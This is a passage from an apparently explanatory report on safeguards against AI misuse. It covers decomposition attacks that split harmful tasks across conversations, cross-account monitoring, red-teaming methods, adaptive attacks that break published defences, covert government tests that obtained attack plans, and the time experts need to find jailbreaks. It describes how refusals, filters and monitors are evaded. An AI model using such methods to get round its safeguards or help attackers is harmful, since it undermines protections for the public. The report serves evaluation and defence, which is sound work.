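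GPT-5 gave the correct answer 1.3 percent of the time when asked directly and 18.7 percent under the most successful jailbreak. Splitting the questions into harmless-looking parts raised the attacker's score to 45.3 percent, and training the weak model on harmless material to split them better raised it to 50.6 percent. The weak model alone did about as well as random guessing, so some of those correct answers were luck. GPT-5 answered only 48 percent of the parts. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, splitting did no better than the best jailbreak (66 and 67 percent), so its advantage seems greatest against models that resist jailbreaks well.

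Spreading the parts over separate conversations can make misuse more likely to succeed. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks, one involving online fraud and the other a crude weapon. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. Over 1,080 runs, the success rate was 18.7 percent when all the parts were in one prompt, 26 percent over several turns of one conversation and 37.4 percent over separate conversations. Refusals became rarer as the parts were spread further apart, which fits the mosaic argument. But two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not noticeably easier to misuse this way.

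Larger models may give more useful parts. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split 600 harmful goals into five questions each and had the same model combine every set of answers. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, judge models often rated the results from larger models as more helpful to an attacker. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19 percent of the questions, more than any other model tested. Its combined answers still compared well with the others because a partial refusal can contain useful information.

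Liao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. Let *R* be the probability that the combined answers form something forbidden, and *R*<sup>∗</sup> the same probability for a model that perfectly reproduces the patterns in its training data. If Δ is how far the real model's average prediction error on a whole answer exceeds the perfect model's, then for *k* questions

$$|R-R^*|\le\sqrt{k\Delta/2}$$

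A better model has a smaller Δ, so its risk must lie closer to *R*<sup>∗</sup>. The bound is very loose for long answers, though. An excess error of only 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over 300 tokens, and for five questions the formula then gives 2.7. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 2.7 is uninformative.

### Monitoring conversations and accounts

Checking the parts one at a time works poorly. Brown and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard 3 could rank parts of refused questions above parts of permitted ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.60, and 0.76 after training on examples of this attack. The remedy is to have the monitor check more of the parts together.

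*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some monitors received only the agent's latest message, and others received the whole conversation. Isak and Dressman's system, *Magnet*, covers all of a user's conversations. Experts list the components that an attack requires, and a model records which of them each conversation has produced. The record is permanent, so harmless requests in between don't erase it. The system flags a user who has collected enough components, but it can detect only attacks that the experts have listed.

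Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, went further by monitoring many accounts together. They cite a real campaign against about 30 targets in which attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic uncovered it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. In the team's simulation, a weaker model could solve none of a set of hard security tasks alone, but it solved 37 to 40 percent of them by giving small pieces to a stronger model. An ordinary monitor caught only about a fifth of these attacks at modest false-positive rates. The new monitor groups similar requests from all accounts and has a language model examine a group once enough suspicion builds up.

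In all three tests, a wider view caught more misuse:

| Test | Caught with the narrower view | Caught with the wider view | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | 78 percent (one message) | 96 percent (whole conversation) | up to 10 percent |
| Isak and Dressman | 45 percent (one session) | 75 percent (all of a user's sessions) | about 2 percent, then 4 percent |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | 55 percent (one account) | 66 percent (many accounts) | 1.5 percent |

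The false-positive rates for *Magnet* are calculated from its published scores, assuming half the 336 test cases were harmless. The figures for the cross-account monitor come from a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The monitor's advantage shrinks as the share of harmless traffic grows, and attacks probably make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of the simulation.

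These false-positive rates are very high for a public chatbot, where nearly all conversations are harmless. Out of a million harmless conversations, the whole-conversation monitor could flag up to 100,000, and the cross-account monitor would refuse about 14,700. Anthropic's latest weapons filter, by comparison, refuses about 500 requests in a million. A company could send flagged conversations to human reviewers instead of blocking them, but then employees would read thousands of innocent people's conversations.

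Monitors also tend to flag users at the wrong time. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, the monitor that caught 96 percent of split tasks raised its first flag during the harmful stage in only 17 percent of them, and it usually reacted too early. Even when judging the agent's actions, most of the models used as monitors flagged 28 to 48 percent of cases in which the agent was about to refuse anyway. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions".

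Monitoring across conversations requires a company to keep and search old ones. Liao and colleagues built a system that retrieves a user's related past questions, and they list consent, retention and access to the records among the unsolved problems. They also warn that such a system can join unrelated questions into what looks like a harmful plan. In their test with real chatbot queries, the system's top match belonged to the right plan about 96 percent of the time. This fell to 77 percent when they added similar questions asked for other purposes.

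A collection of parts is good evidence of misuse only if honest users rarely collect the same ones. Suppose 1 percent of honest users ask for each of the three parts of the bank story. If their requests were independent, only one in a million would ask for all three. But someone writing a financial thriller needs all three, just as the forger does. If one user in 10,000 is writing such a book and one in a million is forging a news report, the monitor will flag 100 novelists for every forger. Account monitoring, like filters on single messages, should work much better against weapons misuse than against forged news.

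### Linking accounts, rate limits and identity checks

A user can get around account monitoring by opening more accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices or internet addresses, but they didn't test this. Linking creates new false positives, because people in one household, office or university may share an internet address or a computer. One person's requests could then count against another.

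Providers can enforce a rate limit without reading what people write, so it intrudes little on privacy. But splitting up a request in these tests took only about five to 12 questions per goal, and the bank story takes three. A limit low enough to prevent either would make a chatbot nearly useless, while a limit of 100 requests a day would still allow 33 such stories. Rate limits are more effective against bulk work. Jones and colleagues found that, because of providers' limits, testing a single capable model on the tweet task took several days.

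Identity checks make rate limits and account bans harder to avoid, because each new account needs another real, borrowed or stolen identity. They also take anonymity away from everyone, including dissidents and reporters with confidential sources, and exclude people who lack the right documents. The company also has to protect the identity records, and a leak could connect real names to private conversations.

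### Several providers and models at home

All these defences depend on one company having enough of the parts. If the user gets the scene from one provider, the background from another and the quotation from a third, each company's records contain a single harmless request. To connect the requests, the companies would have to share their users' conversations or identities with competitors. A user could also send each part to the provider least likely to refuse it. Isak and Dressman expect this to raise success rates further, but each of their attacks used only one family of models.

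An attacker can keep the most revealing steps out of every company's records by running an open-weight model. In several of the experiments above, a model under the attacker's control split the task and joined the answers, so the stronger model's provider never received the plan. If the task needs many parts, the provider might still notice an unusual pattern in them. It can't do so with the bank story, because a small model on the user's own computer can write the whole article.

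## Red teaming and what its results can establish

Nobody can list in advance every way a user might word, disguise or split up a request. Companies therefore let people attack their safeguards. Most of the evidence on how well filters and refusals withstand attack comes from this kind of red teaming.

A red team first defines the forbidden outcome, the attacker's access to the system, the attacker's budget and who will judge the output. For the bank story, the outcome might be a complete news report that a named, solvent bank has failed. The attacker might have an ordinary paid account and two working days, and a newspaper editor might judge whether the report could pass for a real one. The team then searches for an input that produces the outcome.

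*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. Attackers with the most access, such as someone who downloads an open-weight model, can read the model's weights and internal activity. Those at the middle level can send prompts and see the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs. Those with the least access, such as ChatGPT users, can send prompts but see only the finished text. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker also knows how the defence works, since its design may not stay secret.

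A red team's budget can be set in hours, dollars or attempts. Nasr and colleagues used a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. In their view, a defence isn't secure if someone can break it in 24 hours with a cluster of processors. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much time and money an attack takes, because many attackers will give up if it takes long enough.

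### Ways of searching

Most attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the replies, and uses the most promising attempts to guide the next ones. Methods differ mainly in how they generate new attempts.

Human experts guess why the model refused and rewrite the request. They can make progress with very little feedback, but they are expensive and vary in skill. An attacker model automates this by writing an attempt, receiving a score and revising. Reinforcement learning can adjust the attacker model's weights to improve it against one particular target. A genetic algorithm instead keeps a pool of successful attempts and uses a language model to suggest changes to them.

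Gradient search requires the target's weights. It calculates how changing each token of the prompt would affect the probability of a forbidden reply, then makes the changes that look most useful. One well-known version takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens. The calculation treats tokens as if they could change by tiny amounts, but one token has to replace another, so its predictions are often wrong. Someone attacking a hosted model has to develop the string on an open-weight model and hope it works on the hosted one.

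Repeated sampling takes no ingenuity, because the attacker just sends the same request or slight variations of it until the random choice of tokens produces an answer instead of a refusal. Long conversations take more patience, but each message can build on the model's last reply. Transformer's test of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, moved gradually from fiction to real elections.

Skilled teams combine these methods. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. When a chatbot refused a dangerous request, the testers used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied.

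### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

The easiest test is to collect prompts that worked on earlier models and count how many a new model refuses. This works well for checking that old weaknesses haven't returned, but it can make a new model look more robust than it is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar fixed test, for which attacker models wrote prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier models. Those earlier models were bound to do badly on it, so the gap between old and new overstates the improvement.

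OpenAI took two steps to make its tests more informative. Half the prompts in the fixed test came from an attacker model that had not been used in Astra's training. In a separate test, as with GPT-5.6, attackers could adapt to the model's answers. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, which is stronger evidence of real improvement.

Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading fixed tests can be. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero for attackers. For each defence they chose the method they thought most likely to work, and most of their success rates were above 90 percent:

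| Kind of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95 percent |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96 to 98 percent |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100 percent |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100 percent |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96 percent |
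| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90 percent |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71 percent |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | succeeded in every case |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | MELON | 76 percent, or 95 percent with knowledge of the check |

On a fixed set of attacks, by contrast, the reported attack success rate was 2 percent for MetaSecAlign and as low as 1 percent for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

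The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tests, the participants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because the whole group counts as successful if any one of them succeeds. But real attackers have the same advantage when they share what they find.

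Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly meant to stop users from misusing a model. The tests of the other ten involved prompt injection, where the attacker is someone other than the user. The success rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The general conclusion still applies to misuse, because the adaptive attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers were among the most successful.

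### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The term (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is the chance that every attempt fails. With a success rate of 1 percent, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95 percent. Making the model ten times as robust means that the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts:

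| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50 percent chance | Attempts for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7 | 29 |
| 1 percent | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 6,932 | 29,956 |

OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test accounts for repeated attempts: given a budget of *n* attempts, Astra passes only if it resists all *n*. By contrast, the company reports resistance to prompt injection as an average per query, which rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. If attempts were independent, that improvement would raise the number an attacker needs for an even chance of success from about 18 to about 330. This is a large gain, but an automated attacker can make 330 attempts very quickly.

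In practice, attempts aren't independent. If 1 percent of an attacker's prompts always work and the rest never do, sending one randomly chosen prompt 300 times gives only a 1 percent chance of success, whereas sending 300 different prompts gives 95 percent. Attackers also learn from failures, so their later attempts are usually better than their first. Once a prompt works, they can reuse it, so the second fake article may take one attempt even if the first took 300.

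Companies can respond as well, by suspending accounts or blocking a technique they have noticed. If a company suspends an account after a fraction *s* of failed attempts, the chance of succeeding before suspension is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)s}$$

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure carries a 2 percent chance of suspension, an attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are suspended has a 34 percent chance of success per account. Using eight accounts raises this to 96 percent if the company doesn't connect them.

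OpenAI relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow down people seeking biological or chemical weapons. These measures hinder a forger less, because a forger needs to succeed only once.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested whether four commercial chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) would help plan attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released to the public in November, describes the tests. After consulting experts, investigators chose two scenarios, one involving explosives and the other an attack on the electrical grid. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

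GAO's investigators obtained plans from all four platforms and judged them feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. In every case, the platform refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques. The work took less than 12 hours on each platform. The information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

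These tests are good evidence about ordinary access because the investigators faced the complete products, including account suspensions. They show that the safeguards can react to misuse without stopping it. A company that reported only how often its safeguards reacted could have counted all four cases as detections.

Four successes in four attempts don't give a reliable success rate. If only half of such attempts succeeded, four out of four would still succeed about 6 percent of the time. The results also can't show which platform is safest, since each was tested on only one scenario. Measuring how much time the platforms saved would require a comparison group that prepared the same plans with a search engine.

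### How long experts need

AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that its testers had found one for every system they examined. The time varied enormously, as did the times in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of its red team:

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
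| Biological misuse and other harms, same model | 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biology) |
| Latest models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is progress, but it partly depends on what other people had already published. The experts broke the older model with a publicly known weakness and had to invent a new attack for the newer one. If someone published that attack, the next person might need only minutes, until the company fixed the weakness it exploited.

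More capable models aren't automatically harder to break. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). It attributes most of the difference between models to how much effort companies put into safeguards, and most of that effort has gone into biology. In other areas, some requests needed no jailbreak. For example, commercial models accepted roughly half of the plain requests for fake news in JailNewsBench.

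In 2026, experts at AISI still needed only about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, which then gave them hacking advice, The Star reports. Digital Today identifies the model as GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that the model carried out over many turns.

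AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which draws on OpenAI's system card, adds that OpenAI reproduced and blocked those specific attacks before release.

These times are closer to the GAO's than they first appear. Both groups succeeded within about a working day, but AISI's specialists were looking for a reusable method, which is harder to get than a single plan. The GAO's scenarios also didn't involve biology, and safeguards tend to be weaker in other fields.

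FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars instead of hours. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke known jailbreaks into small building blocks, recombined them automatically and ran the same attacks on four models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Finding one that worked in every subject cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000 if one existed.

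The dollar figures are for an attacker who combines building blocks at random. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report behind the rankings, FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. Expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, so a skilled attacker would probably pay less.

Such comparisons are possible only if independent testers can use the models. AISI works with companies before release, but Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes reports in September that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models.

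### What counts as success, and who judges it

An attack success rate depends heavily on how testers define success. JailNewsBench counts any reply that isn't a refusal, while Anthropic's weapons tests required at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. OpenAI's adaptive test scores whether a reply could meaningfully help with the harmful request. A vague, useless answer would count as a success under the first definition but not the other two. Testers who report only that the model complied therefore leave out much of what a company needs to know. AISI warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a beginner to use.

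Red teams often produce more replies than people can read, so they use a language model or a classifier as the judge. If the judge recognises a share *c* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of failures, the measured rate *m* is related to the true rate *r* by

$$m=cr+f(1-r), \qquad r=\frac{m-f}{c-f}$$

Suppose a judge correctly identifies 90 percent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5 percent of failed ones as successes. A measured success rate of 10 percent would then mean a true rate of about 5.9 percent, and there may have been no real successes if the measured rate is 5 percent.

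This correction works only if the judge's error rates hold for the replies in the test, and attacks can change those rates. An automated search keeps whatever scores well, so it favours replies that fool the judge as well as replies that are actually harmful. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) avoided language-model judges, citing evidence that their accuracy often falls to chance under attack.

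A judge can also count successful attacks as failures. If it recognises harmful answers only in plain English, it will miss an answer in another language or in code that the attacker can read. Checking the reported successes by hand doesn't reveal these cases, so testers also have to read a sample of the reported failures.

### The quality of jailbroken answers

Correctly judging that a model complied doesn't show that its answer was any good. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much jailbreaks reduce the quality of answers. Dangerous answers are hard to grade, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals. The jailbroken answers were up to 92 percent less accurate, though the loss varied widely between jailbreaks.

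AISI's results are less reassuring. The universal jailbreaks in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Penligent notes that the universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also seemed not to reduce its performance on public hacking tests.

These findings are compatible. Some disguises make a model less capable, as in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, but experts with several hours can keep looking until they find a method without that drawback. The loss of quality is therefore an obstacle to someone who copies the first jailbreak they find, but a company can't count on it to stop a skilled attacker.

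### From effort to risk

A developer that knows how long a jailbreak takes still has to decide whether that is long enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to make that decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The paper's hypothetical developer has a red team estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, then enters this estimate into a model of how much that effort would deter misuse.

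A simplified calculation shows how the parts fit together. Let *N* be the number of people who would try to cause a certain harm in a year, and *S* the share of them willing to spend the effort that a jailbreak takes. Let *a* be the chance that someone succeeds with an unguarded model, *b* the chance without any model, and *Q* the fraction of *a* that remains when the attacker has only jailbroken answers. The number of successes the model adds is

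$$N \cdot S \cdot (Qa-b)$$

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 people attempt misuse, and that 2 percent would succeed with an unguarded model and 0.5 percent without one. Suppose also that jailbroken answers keep 90 percent of the unguarded model's value.

| Safeguards | Share who persist | Successes added per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 15 |
| A jailbreak takes 10 minutes | 80 percent | 10.4 |
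| A jailbreak takes 7 hours | 10 percent | 1.3 |

An imperfect safeguard can be well worth having. In this example, an expert can still break the safeguards every time, but making the jailbreak take seven hours instead of ten minutes prevents about nine successes a year.

The estimate can change quickly after release. If someone publishes the seven-hour jailbreak in a form that takes ten minutes to use, the estimated added successes rise from 1.3 a year to 10.4 a year. If the company blocks it after four weeks, the total for the year is about 2.0. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating the estimate during deployment, so that they can respond as threats appear. The safety case then depends partly on how quickly the company finds and fixes jailbreaks.

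Red teaming can supply only some of the numbers needed to estimate added successes. It can measure how long a jailbreak takes and how good the answers are, although experts' times have to be adjusted for beginners, who AISI expects would take far longer. Nobody can directly observe how many people want to cause the harm or when they would give up. The estimate is proportional to both, so if the true number of people is ten times the estimated number, the number of added successes is also ten times higher.

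Attackers can also switch models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. The relevant measure is then the effort needed to break the easiest model that is good enough for the task. If Grok 4.5 is good enough, the $14,000 estimate for its competitors is a poor guide to the total risk. A strong safeguard helps most when the protected model can do something that weaker models can't, and AISI argues that it can then give society time to prepare before other models catch up.

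For a single fake article, *Qa* − *b* is close to zero whatever the safeguards, because a competent writer barely needs a model.

### When the search finds nothing

A long run of failed attempts puts a statistical upper limit on the success rate, just as a run of harmless replies does for a single prompt. But the limit applies only to attempts chosen in the same way. FAR.AI tested random combinations of its own jailbreak building blocks, so its results can show how rare success is among those combinations, but not whether a technique it left out could work. FAR.AI says its results are "not a certificate of safety".

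Red-teaming results depend heavily on the search, as tests of GPT-5.6 illustrate. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the released model, while AISI's experts had found several in earlier versions, some within hours. OpenAI had blocked those particular attacks by then, so the two results are consistent. But AISI had succeeded in every round before launch, so other jailbreaks probably remained.

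Even very long searches can miss a method that someone discovers later. AISI reports that more than 3,700 hours of human attacks on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had produced only one complete success before an automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, broke them. Another thousand hours of the same testing might not have revealed the weakness, because the new attack searched differently and at a scale no human tester could match.

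A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a safeguard that has withstood many attacks may still fail against another. Nasr and colleagues accept this limit and ask that testers try as hard as they can to break a defence before reporting that they failed. Such a report is more convincing if the testers were skilled, knew how the defence worked and had an incentive to break it.

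## Whether a smaller output space makes a model predictable enough to be safe

If a model's list of permitted replies is short enough, a company can read every reply before release, whereas red teams can't try every prompt. Supporters of restriction conclude that a small output space makes a model predictable, and therefore safe enough to release. Critics point to narrow chatbots that users have steered far outside their purpose. The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because "predictable" can mean at least three different things.

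### Form, average behaviour and worst case

A developer may know the form of a model's outputs, for example that each is a valid record or one of 700 approved sentences. They may know the model's average behaviour, such as how often it answers ordinary customers wrongly. Or they may know the worst output anyone can get from it, which is what matters for targeted misuse.

A developer who knows one of these may know little about the others. The schema that left out Canberra fixed the form of every answer but made them all wrong. A model that fails once in 100,000 ordinary uses can still fail every time on one odd prompt. A help bot with 700 approved sentences can't return the bank story, but it might choose the wrong sentence for a third of its customers.

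A known form does settle the worst case under two conditions. Let *S* be a closed output space and *h(y)* the harm that output *y* does. Whatever prompt *x* a user writes, the reply *y(x)* belongs to *S*, so

$$\max_x \, h(y(x)) \le \max_{y\in S} \, h(y)$$

If a model can return only items from a fixed list *S*, its worst reply is no worse than the worst item on the list. The developer can use this bound only if *S* is small enough to examine and the harm depends on the reply alone. A record with a free-text field fails the first condition, because the field can hold any article. Fabricated news fails the second, because the harm from an article saying that a bank has failed depends on whether the bank really has failed and on what the user does with the article.

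People who favour restriction often know only the form a model's outputs take, and they draw conclusions about the worst case without checking these conditions. Their critics often respond with evidence about average behaviour, or about products that were never limited to a fixed set of outputs.

### The case for restriction

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe a model's average behaviour as highly predictable and its specific behaviour as unpredictable. As developers add parameters, data and computing power in the right proportions, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, but particular abilities can appear much more suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8 percent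 right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 percent. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can write, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average barely moves. The researchers compare this to weather, which is harder to forecast for a single day than as a seasonal average.

They trace much of the unpredictability to open-ended inputs and outputs. Users can type anything, so a developer may not discover a model's harmful ability until someone's input brings it out. Outputs are also hard to predict even when the input is fixed. If so, restricting both inputs and outputs should make the model more predictable.

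Security engineers reach the same conclusion by assuming the worst about the model. Willison recommends treating anyone who can get malicious text into a prompt as having complete control over the output. On that assumption, the model's training and good average record offer no protection, and only limits outside the model can contain the damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly design systems so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action once the model has read it.

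They work through several designs for a furniture shop's chatbot. In the loosest, a classifier checks whether each message concerns furniture. The chatbot stays nearly as useful, but the classifier makes one decision for the whole message, so an unrelated request can get through if the message also asks about sofas. In a stricter design, the system compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out a request only if the message is similar enough. Someone could still fool the comparison, but presumably every request on the list is safe to carry out. However, the system also rejects honest requests that nobody thought to list. A third design lets the model write its own replies, but deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a database query, so the customer's wording can't affect how the model presents the results.

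Large companies do run closed systems. Bank of America trained its assistant, Erica, to recognise millions of customer questions and answer them from a library of more than 700 responses (Bank of America, 2025). According to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, Erica relies on older language technology and curated answers, unlike the generative models that rival banks have given their employees. The bank reports that more than 98 percent of users find the information they need. It has also updated Erica over 75,000 times since launch, so a closed system can still need a lot of upkeep.

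In *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026), Jeffrey Snover, a retired Microsoft and Google engineer, imagines the extreme case of a system that can return only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However intelligent the model inside it, the system can only label pictures of food. Snover would call this system safe, but he wouldn't call the same model safe if it recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor to check them.

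Snover's emergency room example also shows that a small output space isn't enough to make a model safe. A hospital could limit the model to "admit" and "send home", and one wrong answer could still kill a patient. The hot-dog system also has only two possible answers, but it is safe because both are harmless where people use it.

### Narrow products with open output spaces

The makers of the text game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Ganguli and colleagues report that players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which let them use GPT-3's general abilities through the game.

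In March 2026, a user posted an answer that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, had given to a technical question about robotics. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* (2026) describes the outlet's own attempts to jailbreak Rufus, which were less successful than the title suggests. Rufus explained the difference between two processor designs, but one reader pointed out that this is a fair question for a shop that sells computers. Rufus also began to answer a question about whether the AI bubble would burst, then stopped partway. The other attempts failed.

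The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reports a clearer failure, in which someone got a chatbot for the clothing company Gap to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The startup Sierra, whose software the chatbot was built on, apologised to Gap. One of the article's reporters then tried the chatbots of two software companies. One chatbot recommended how much vodka to buy for a party and gave medical and legal advice about an injured guest, and the other gave advice on taking psychedelic mushrooms.

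All these products had a narrow purpose, but their models could still write about almost anything. Whatever kept them on topic only made off-topic replies less likely. The cases are good evidence that a developer can't infer a small output space from a product's purpose. A fixed list of outputs would have prevented every one of these replies, so the cases don't count against that kind of restriction.

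A forger gains little from using a shop's chatbot to reach a general model, since other chatbots will write the same text. But if the forger got a bank's own chatbot to announce that the bank had failed, they would have a genuine screenshot from the bank's website, which no other model could supply. Olson (2025), in *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*, describes companies giving up open chat because they fear liability and loss of control. Olson thinks their products may be safer and more focused, though less impressive.

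### Harm that depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a broader objection. They argue that no amount of work on a model can make it safe against misuse, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the criminal never has to show the model the malicious web page or file. A model could therefore reliably avoid writing phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails at all.

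Similarly, even if a model refused every request for false information, a propagandist could ask it for accurate news summaries and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

They allow exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and want models to refuse to produce it. At first they also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but they withdrew this example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think a developer can reasonably block all nudes, because this inconveniences users far less than blocking all emails would. So a restriction can be worthwhile even when the harm depends on context, if the developer is willing to block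 the harmless cases too.

Restricting a model to a fixed list of outputs is an extreme way of giving up flexibility for predictability. A help bot that can only display 700 approved sentences can't write a phishing email. But context can still make an approved sentence harmful. If a bank's list includes "Transfers are temporarily unavailable", someone could get the bot to display it, perhaps even when it is true, and post a screenshot with the claim that the bank has collapsed.

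Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where the harm happens, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also expect companies to find it easier to detect misuse afterwards than to prevent it during a conversation, because an investigator can review hundreds of requests from one account and connect them to a real campaign.

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Cullen accepts many of their points but holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Later evidence about weapons supports this. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist. Certainty may require that, but Anthropic's filters have since made weapons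 information considerably harder to get while refusing about one ordinary request in 2,000. Nobody has found a way to block fabricated news that refuses so few ordinary requests.

Snover starts from nearly the same premise, that safety belongs to whole systems, but concludes that an engineer can make a system safe by limiting what the model inside it can do. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, find the same division in engineering practice. Traditional safety engineers assess a machine in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads and in certain weather. Researchers who study the most advanced AI models usually ask about dangers apart from any particular use, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. A fixed list of outputs is easy to defend to traditional safety engineers because somebody has already decided where and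 how people will use the product.

### How restrictions change a model's usual answers

A developer who can't determine the worst case may still hope that a restriction makes a model's average behaviour steadier. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, tested changes of this kind on a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by asking it the same question many times and counting the different answers.

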